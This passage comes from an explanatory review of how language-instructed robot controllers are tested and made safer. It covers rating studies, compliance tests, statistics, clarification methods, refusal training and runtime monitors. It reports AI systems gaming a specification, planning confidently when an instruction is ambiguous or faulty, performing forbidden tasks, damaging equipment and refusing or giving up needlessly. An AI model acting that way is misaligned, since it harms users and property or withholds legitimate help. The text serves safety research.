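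A high score is also no protection against a bad translation. A vehicle can satisfy the rule G(blue → F yellow) by never entering blue, and its robustness score rises the further from blue it parks. If the person wanted a trip to blue, the worst behaviour gets the best score. (This is why Dai and colleagues checked their feasible runs against the original sentence as well as the formulas.)

### Fifty-seven raters and a five-point scale

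No simple formula captures a "sad walk". Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, asked people to judge this and 18 other short behaviours, including bows, kicks and a handstand, by four simulated robots. They compared four ways for GPT-6 Astra to set up the training:

- Eureka-style: Astra revises the reward after each round and uses no example motion.
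- One-shot: Astra designs a motion for the robot to imitate, then leaves it fixed.
- RoboForge, the researchers' own method: Astra can revise both the motion and the reward after reviewing the trained robot's behaviour.
- Unguided: Astra chooses its own approach.

Each of the 57 participants rated some of the 19 tasks. For each task, they read the instruction and watched four videos, one per method, shown in random order and labelled only A to D. They scored each video from 1 to 5 in whole numbers and could give videos the same score.

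The scale puts following the instruction before quality of execution. A video scores 1 if the robot largely fails to do the task, and 3 if it partly or mostly does the task with noticeable shortcomings. It can score 4 or 5 only if the robot does what the instruction asks, and smoothness and stability decide between those two. Participants were also told in the guidelines not to prefer one way of doing the task over another if both met the request. This suits short instructions, which many different runs can satisfy.

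RoboForge averaged 3.97, the unguided version 3.61, one-shot 3.60 and Eureka-style 2.10. The Eureka-style version tried only four rewards per task, far fewer than the original Eureka, so its low score is weak evidence of how well Eureka itself performs.

Li and colleagues report standard deviations but no measure of agreement between raters. Most of the standard deviations combine several tasks, so they reflect differences between tasks as well as disagreement between raters. The exception is for a gorilla-shaped robot, which had only one walking task. Fourteen people rated its four videos, and the standard deviations for those videos ranged from 0.36 to 0.85 points, so the raters agreed fairly closely. An intraclass correlation would have measured agreement more directly. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, uses one to compare human labels with automated ones.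 The version it uses falls if one rater always gives higher scores than another, which an ordinary correlation would not detect.

Another limitation, which more raters would not have fixed, is that there was only one video for each method and task. The ratings can be very reliable for those 76 videos without showing whether a second training run would turn out as well.

Li and colleagues also calculated physical measures over each run, which sometimes didn't match the raters' scores. On the four-legged Go2 robot, Eureka-style controllers walked straighter than RoboForge's, with an average heading error of 0.008 radians against 0.0135, but raters scored their walking lower, at 3.00 against 3.76. The gorilla moved more smoothly with one-shot training than with RoboForge but also received a lower rating, 3.14 against 3.77. A robot that stood still facing the right way would score perfectly on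 heading error, foot slip and joint smoothness without walking at all.

### Four conditions for testing compliance

To show that the robot acted because of the words, an experiment must compare runs with different instructions. It needs at least four conditions, all with the same starting positions.

| Condition | What should happen | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene, different instructions | The behaviour changes to match | Translation error if the formal objective stayed the same, otherwise learning error |
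| Same instruction, different words | The behaviour still meets the request | Translation error if the formal objective changed its meaning, otherwise learning error |
| No instruction | Success falls to the level of guessing | Measurement error, because the test gives credit for following words that the robot never received |
| Impossible instruction, such as a request for a mug that isn't there | The robot does nothing or reports the problem | Translation error if the formal objective drops or replaces the mug, learning error if the policy just does a familiar task |

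For a VLA, which has no formal objective, failures in the first two conditions count as learning errors. The impossible instruction also tests the judge. No run can succeed, so the fraction of these runs that the judge passes is its false-positive rate, and nobody has to label the videos to measure it.

A controller can easily pass any one of these conditions for the wrong reason. For example, a robot that always fetches the ketchup will pass when a request for ketchup is reworded, and one that freezes at any unusual input will do well when the instruction is missing or impossible. A controller has to pass all four conditions to show that it responds to what the words mean.

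The different instructions must include some that the controller has not seen in training. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy that received a task number instead of a sentence. On LIBERO Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded in 98.8% of runs. This was less than one percentage point below the best published result. The policy would pass a test that switched among the ten familiar instructions, even though it does not process language.

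The test should also use movements that the robot has already mastered, so that poor movement isn't mistaken for a failure to follow the instruction. In another benchmark, Jiang and colleagues reversed an instruction, so that the robot had to stack the yellow block on the green one. The performance of the two lower-scoring policies fell most with this change. The two higher-scoring ones handled it but did much worse when the target block stood on another block instead of the table. Scoring the choice of goal separately from the movement, as RoboFollow does with its Intent and Execution Scores, helps to distinguish choosing the wrong goal from moving badly.

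### Eighteen out of twenty

A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs has an observed success rate of 90%, but its true rate could be much lower. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the top. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends the Wilson interval or an exact method for rates near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

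where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70% to 97%.

Suppose an older policy succeeded in 14 of 20 runs and a newer one in 18 of 20. The difference of 20 percentage points is not statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples (p = 0.24). According to *Physical AI*, researchers need about 356 independent runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%.

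*PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers that tested vision-language-action models on real robots and found that 10 to 20 runs per condition was typical. None of the 13 gave confidence intervals. *RoboLab* (2026) estimates that ten runs leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and advises at least 100 runs for any claim about a single task.

Simulated benchmarks allow more runs, but the gaps between leading policies are often tiny. Using published averages, Jiang and colleagues could confirm a statistically significant improvement for only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Some of the other improvements may be real, since the averages alone are often not enough to tell.

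These formulas also assume that the runs are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, warns that each job depends on the state the earlier ones left behind. Twenty jobs in one session may therefore provide much less evidence than 20 separate sessions.

The failures that matter most for compliance are often large enough to detect in a few runs. If a robot completes the task in 18 of 20 runs with the instruction and 2 of 20 without it, the 95% confidence intervals are 70–97% and 3–30%. These don't overlap, so 20 runs per condition are plenty, whereas ranking two good policies takes hundreds.

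### Stopping early without fooling oneself

If a result falls just short of significance, running ten more trials and repeating a standard test raises the risk of a false positive, because each test is another chance to get one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with Barnard's test, a common method for comparing two success rates. Repeating the test as results came in produced more false positives than its stated rate allows.

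The STEP method lets an evaluator compare two policies repeatedly as trials accumulate. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false positive, and STEP spreads that risk over the trials. With a maximum of 50 trials per policy and a risk of 5%, each pair of trials, one per policy, may add 0.1 percentage points to the risk. After each pair, the evaluator uses a precalculated table to decide whether to declare one policy better or continue.

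In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded on a real robot in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have settled the comparison after 19 trials of each version, or 23 if the evaluator had allowed for up to 500. In another, two VLAs put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. STEP reached no decision, though a researcher who looked only at the percentages would probably have concluded that the second VLA was better.

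*Beyond Binary Success* extends the idea to partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

new X = old X × [1 + ξ (r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' progress, scored from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets using earlier trials. To limit the risk of wrongly favouring the new policy to 5%, the evaluator declares it better when X reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the new policy is no better, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If ξ stayed at 0.5 and the new policy always scored 0.4 higher, X would grow by 20% with each pair of trials and pass 20 on the 17th. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only success or failure.

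### Blind comparisons on real robots

An evaluator who knows which policy is the new one may give it an easier layout or a kinder score. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) hid the policies' identities from evaluators at seven universities. For each comparison, a central server assigned two unnamed policies to an evaluator, who arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, and ran both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which one they preferred and explained why. Because evaluators wrote the instructions themselves, they could judge the runs by what they had meant.

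In RoboArena, evaluators made 612 blind comparisons, each between two of seven policies. After each comparison, they also scored the other five policies on the same task. The scores from all 4,284 runs provided a reference ranking, which the blind comparisons matched better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The reference ranking somewhat favours RoboArena because it used the same tasks and included the same runs as the blind comparisons.

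Evaluators often gave two policies equal progress scores but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. These pairs would have tied on a coded test.

Nguyen and colleagues used a similar method on a much larger scale in September and October 2026. Operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, made 5,699 comparisons of five VLAs and three general-purpose models. In matched runs against VLAs, Claude Opus 5.5 made about 12 percentage points more progress on average and GPT-6 Astra about 11 points more, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

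A high rank is not evidence of reliability, however, since no system succeeded in more than 13% of runs in each of six task categories. Rankings also need a lot of data. A random sample of about 1,100 comparisons put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data set, and reaching 95% took about 4,800. Choosing the most uncertain pairs cut the number needed for 90% to 400–500. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites in half, the two halves agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs for two types of robot but only 59% for a third, compared with 50% from guessing.

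Each evaluator chooses a different scene and task, so these comparisons are poorly suited to changing one thing at a time, as Atreya and colleagues acknowledge. They can show which of two policies people prefer, but a four-condition test is better at showing whether the words of the instruction made the difference.

### Does a simulator give the same answer?

Testing in simulation is cheaper than testing on real robots, and several groups have measured how well simulated results predict real success. They mostly use Pearson's correlation r, which is 1 if real success rates plotted against simulated ones lie exactly on a rising straight line.

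*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real tasks from RoboArena and found a correlation of 0.96. For opening and closing things, the correlation was positive but less certain because there were fewer real runs. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies over three tasks. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a real workspace in simulation, found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks.

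The DREAM figures are weaker evidence than they appear because each is based on only three policies. With three data points, unrelated numbers give a correlation of 0.98 or stronger, positive or negative, about 13% of the time.

A high correlation also doesn't mean the success rates match. If three policies succeed in 50%, 70% and 90% of real runs and 40%, 60% and 80% of simulated ones, r is exactly 1. In DREAM, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which used a video generator as the simulator, ranked eight policies accurately but gave success rates that were too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found simulated scores slightly higher than the real ones. These simulators are therefore more useful for choosing between policies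 than for deciding whether one is reliable enough to use.

Researchers also report the mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that when the simulator ranks policies in the wrong order, this metric penalises each mistake by the gap between their real success rates. If real success rates are 80%, 70% and 40% and the simulator swaps the top two, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.067. DREAM scored zero on both tasks, so it ranked all three policies correctly.

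None of these figures validates the check itself. DREAM applied the same success criteria in simulation and on the robot, as a fair comparison requires. If those criteria did not count a broken glass as a failure, the mistake would occur in both places and the correlation would be just as high. A simulated result for one wording of an instruction also may not hold for the wording a user chooses. In MolmoSpaces, the success rates of Physical Intelligence's policies changed with the prompt, and phrases that were common in the training data worked better.

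## Can a controller notice an unclear, impossible or unsafe instruction?

Someone who says "put the bowl in the microwave" may have overlooked that there are two bowls, that one of them is metal, or that the microwave is away for repair. A human helper would ask which bowl, keep the metal one out of the microwave without being told, and report that the microwave is missing. A controller can do the same only if it detects the problem and can respond in some way other than carrying out the instruction.

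### Asking when several actions are plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask about an unclear instruction. It works in four steps:

1. An LLM reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, then writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. Software adds E, "an option not listed here".
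2. The LLM chooses a letter, and software records the probability it gives to each one.
3. Software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Conformal prediction, which is related to the method NL2RCtrl uses to decide when to abstain, sets the threshold. It uses a calibration set of 400 situations in which a person has marked the right action. For a target of 85%, software ranks the 400 probabilities that the LLM gave to the right action and takes the 341st highest as the threshold. A new situation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its right action has at least a 341/401, or 85%, chance of reaching the threshold.

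Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.20.

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| A: plastic bowl | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B: metal bowl | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C: both bowls | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| D: plate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| E: not listed | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The first instruction leaves both A and B, so the robot asks, while the second leaves only A, so it acts. If the LLM had given the plastic bowl 0.75 and the metal one 0.15 in the first case, the robot would have acted without asking, and a person who wanted the metal bowl would have got the wrong one. The 85% target allows for such mistakes. A stricter target lowers the threshold, so the robot asks more often.

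The guarantee also assumes that the list of objects is right, that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, and that the person answers correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo relies on the last assumption but does nothing to make its questions easy to answer.

In an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a right action in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%. The robot completed the task in 76% of trials, compared with 51% when it never asked for help. It asked a question in 67% of trials. In a longer task, sorting toy food by preferences it only partly knew, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. Labelling the 400 calibration examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

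### How many of the questions are needed?

Many of these instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a high rate of questions is partly appropriate. But *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) reran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on KnowNo's own set of 300 kitchen tasks, and it asked questions about 80% of them. By *AmbiK*'s count, 170 of the 300 are ambiguous. Even if KnowNo asked about all 170, it must also have asked about more than half of the clear tasks.

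Their own test has 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with one clear and one ambiguous instruction. They expect a robot to ask about preferences, such as which of two mugs to use, but to know without asking that vegetables need washing before they go into a salad. KnowNo and two similar methods tended to ask either almost always or almost never. With GPT-4, KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous instruction than for the clear one in only 16% of pairs. Having the LLM label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate predictions in most cases. These LLMs are old, and newer ones may be better at telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones. KnowNo's guarantee holds even with a poor LLM, because calibration makes the robot ask more often.

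The newer method in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) accounts for what the robot can do as well as what the person might mean. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a learned model predicts the result of each. A VLM then describes the results in words and judges which fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice. Conformal prediction again decides which choices remain. The robot acts if a single result remains and asks for clarification if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer the arm.

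The VLM tends to be overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues first have it list the instruction's possible meanings, with a probability for each. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list has to allow for a left-handed person even if all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. When they told the VLM to reason step by step instead, it labelled nearly everything ambiguous, and the rate of questions approached 100%. With their method, asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over the same system without calibration. That is three more successes in 20 trials, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

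A controller that asks for clarification less often can make more mistakes without warning. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) describes a system that tries to fill in what a surgeon left out and flags uncertain cases. Of 60 ambiguous requests, it resolved 35, flagged 16 and failed on nine. Those nine are about a fifth of the requests it didn't flag, which is a high failure rate for surgery.

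Without any such method, models hardly ever ask for clarification. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs as planners that write steps for a robot to follow. Each of the 6,069 test cases paired a picture with an instruction that the robot should not simply carry out. When several objects fitted the description, the VLMs held back or asked in only 2.6% of cases on average. They usually picked one object and wrote a confident plan for it. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to hold back, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to find a workaround.

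### Objects that aren't there

The same planners did better when the object was missing altogether, but still held back in only 41.3% of cases. Across all eight kinds of faulty instruction, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots, held back in 16.5%.

On 1,000 of the instructions, adding a paragraph to the prompt about when to hold back raised the rate at which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did so from 18.2% to 90.8%. Adding examples as well raised it to 93.6%. This remedy needs no training and adds hardly any delay. How often it would take up people's attention with needless refusals is unknown, because every instruction in the test was faulty and a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. Such refusals are a real possibility, since *VLN-NF* (2026), which sends simulated agents to look for objects that may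 be absent, found that adding a "not found" action could make an agent give up too early.

Most robot policies can't reply in words, so they need a different remedy. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained IVA, a VLA that can answer before it moves. Its training data mixed ordinary instructions with two kinds of instruction based on false premises. Some named a plausible object that was absent, such as a safe when the scene had a jar, and IVA was trained to say so and suggest the jar. Others were absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and IVA was trained to decline them.

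On nine simulated tasks, IVA detected every instruction with a plausible false premise and redirected it to the right object. It detected all the instructions with absurd premises on seven tasks and 80% on the other two. The same kind of model without this training detected none of either kind. With valid instructions, IVA's success rate was 42.7%, compared with 38.7% for the other model, so it can't have been rejecting valid instructions wholesale. IVA did worse than the other model on three tasks, but by only two or three runs out of 25 on each.

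The perfect correction rate is less impressive than it sounds because each scene was built for one task, so IVA could have learned to suggest whatever object that task normally involves. A scene with several possible objects, such as a kitchen with a jar, a drawer and a tin, would be a harder test. Training took eight hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and each correction requires a reply from the person using the system.

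### A failed task is not a refusal

When a VLA outputs only movements, researchers have to infer from them whether it noticed a problem with the instruction. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) changed LIBERO instructions so that they contradicted themselves, named an absent object, gave a false position or asked for something physically impossible. They ran eight VLAs on each faulty instruction and on its valid original, from the same starting position. The table shows how often four of the VLAs completed the original task. The last column covers only cases where the VLA succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the faulty one. It shows how far the arm still moved towards the object, as a share of its approach in the valid run.

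| Policy | Completed, valid instruction | Completed, faulty instruction | Approach in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% |

OpenVLA's arm usually still reached for the object and failed later, which Hou and colleagues call failed persistence. Counting only completed tasks therefore makes OpenVLA look the most cautious. The term doesn't describe every failure, as some runs departed from the original behaviour early on.

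Completing the task despite a faulty instruction isn't always bad. Someone who says the bowl is left of the stove when it is on the right may still want the bowl. But the policies did the original task even more often when the instruction contradicted itself than when it gave the wrong position, so they probably weren't inferring what the user meant.

Telling these policies to check the instruction first did not reliably help. It cut π0-FAST's completion of faulty tasks by 20.8 percentage points, but it also cut completion of valid tasks by 38.8 points. None of the eight VLAs changed in the intended direction on all four measures of movement. The warning worked very well on planners, but it seems to have been just more unfamiliar text to policies trained on short commands.

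### Judging danger and holding back

Asking the person doesn't always keep the metal bowl out of the microwave. If the person absent-mindedly chooses it, KnowNo microwaves it and counts the task as a success. The robot itself has to apply the rule that metal doesn't go in a microwave. For this reason, Ivanova and colleagues put safety in a separate category, with cases such as choosing a microwave-safe plate for chicken wings. They are more tolerant of obvious questions in this category because a wrong guess can hurt someone.

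One way to supply such knowledge is a constitution, a written list of rules that a model consults when judging an action. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether models recognise undesirable robot behaviour. Automatically amending one generated constitution raised agreement with the desired answers from 68.7% to 80.6%, which still left about one answer in five wrong. The test covers only the model's answers about actions.

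Detecting that an action is forbidden doesn't help if the controller performs it anyway. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) put "do not" in front of π0.5's usual instructions, and the robot completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal wording. GPT-6 Astra understands instructions far better than π0.5, but it still damaged equipment when it controlled real robots.

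Training can stop a policy from doing a particular task, but a test from the starting position can overstate how well this works. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by letting an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then handing control to a policy trained not to do it. Some of the trained policies never turned on a stove when they were in control from the start, but did so in every run when they took over halfway. Others stopped the task by dropping the bottle they were holding.

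Liu and colleagues' remedy, SAFI, teaches the policy a safe alternative to the forbidden task. They take recordings of that task, replace the action at every moment with "keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is", and train the policy on these actions alongside the normal ones for all its other tasks. The table compares the SAFI policy with three others after a handover, with results averaged over three groups of LIBERO tasks.

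| Policy | Completed forbidden task | Drops and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained to avoid the demonstrated actions | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Trained to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The policy in the second row blocked most forbidden tasks but caused more incidents than the original. In every run, it sent commands at the limit of what the arm's controller accepts. SAFI lowered success on permitted tasks from 99.2% to 96.9% in one group and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another.

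SAFI doesn't judge danger itself, so a person has to name each forbidden task, supply recordings of it and retrain the policy. The method also applies only where holding still is safe, which Liu and colleagues checked beforehand with a scripted hold. A robot holding a pan over a flame would need a different response. To avoid a danger nobody listed, such as setting a full cup down on a laptop, a robot would need both a model that recognises the problem in the scene and a policy that stops when told.

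### Watching the robot while it works

Some problems appear only after the robot has started. Agia's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes Sentinel, a system that runs two monitors alongside a policy and stops the robot if either raises an alarm.

The first monitor looks for erratic behaviour. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. A policy that first plans to pass a box on the left and then on the right is probably in trouble. Since a good policy may have several acceptable plans, the monitor samples many plans each time and compares the two distributions. It adds up the differences over the run:

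η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

Each D measures how far one set of plans has shifted from the previous set. The alarm sounds when η passes a level that 95% of known successful runs stayed below. False alarms should therefore affect at most about 5% of successful runs under the same conditions. That rate may not hold in unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor may miss some failures.

A policy can also fail consistently, for example by standing still. The second monitor is a VLM that receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. It needs the video, since GPT-4o given only a single image raised a false alarm on every successful run of a simulated box-closing task.

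Agia tested both monitors on a real robot pushing a chair, using ten failed runs and ten successful ones.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| VLM (GPT-4o) | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

With ten runs of each kind, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 72–100% for failures caught and 2–40% for false alarms. In the simulated box task, the two monitors together caught every erratic failure but interrupted 13% of successful runs. In tests where robots mostly stalled or drifted, the first monitor alone caught 44% of failures and the two together caught 93%.

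Calibration needs only 10 to 50 successful runs, and the first monitor is fast enough to stop a robot that is flailing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but far too slow for one about to knock over a glass. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can take up much of a person's attention. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, and its monitor catches every failure but interrupts one successful run in ten, the person gets five real alarms and nine or ten false ones.

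The first monitor would also miss the error if a policy fetched the ketchup when someone had asked for milk, because the policy's plans would agree with one another. The VLM has the task description, so it might detect the error, but VLM judges often accept this kind of mistake, as they did when a robot opened the wrong drawer.

### Stepping in during a task

After an alarm, the easiest way for a person to help is with a sentence such as "move further right before you grip". For the VLAs that Park and colleagues tested, this worked less well than letting the robot try again without instruction. π0.7 did better in its developers' own tests, where a person could talk it through loading an air fryer, but this requires someone to stand beside the robot and give it each step.

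A person can instead steer the arm by hand. When Yuan and colleagues' robot placed cups in bins, a person had to control 6% of its steps on average. That share rose to 10% when the person watched every run and stepped in at will, and to 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered the request. The 6% understates the demand on the person, because Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as one robot step, however long the person took to answer. They also used the corrections to train a small addition to the policy, which raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15 percentage points in both real-robot tasks.
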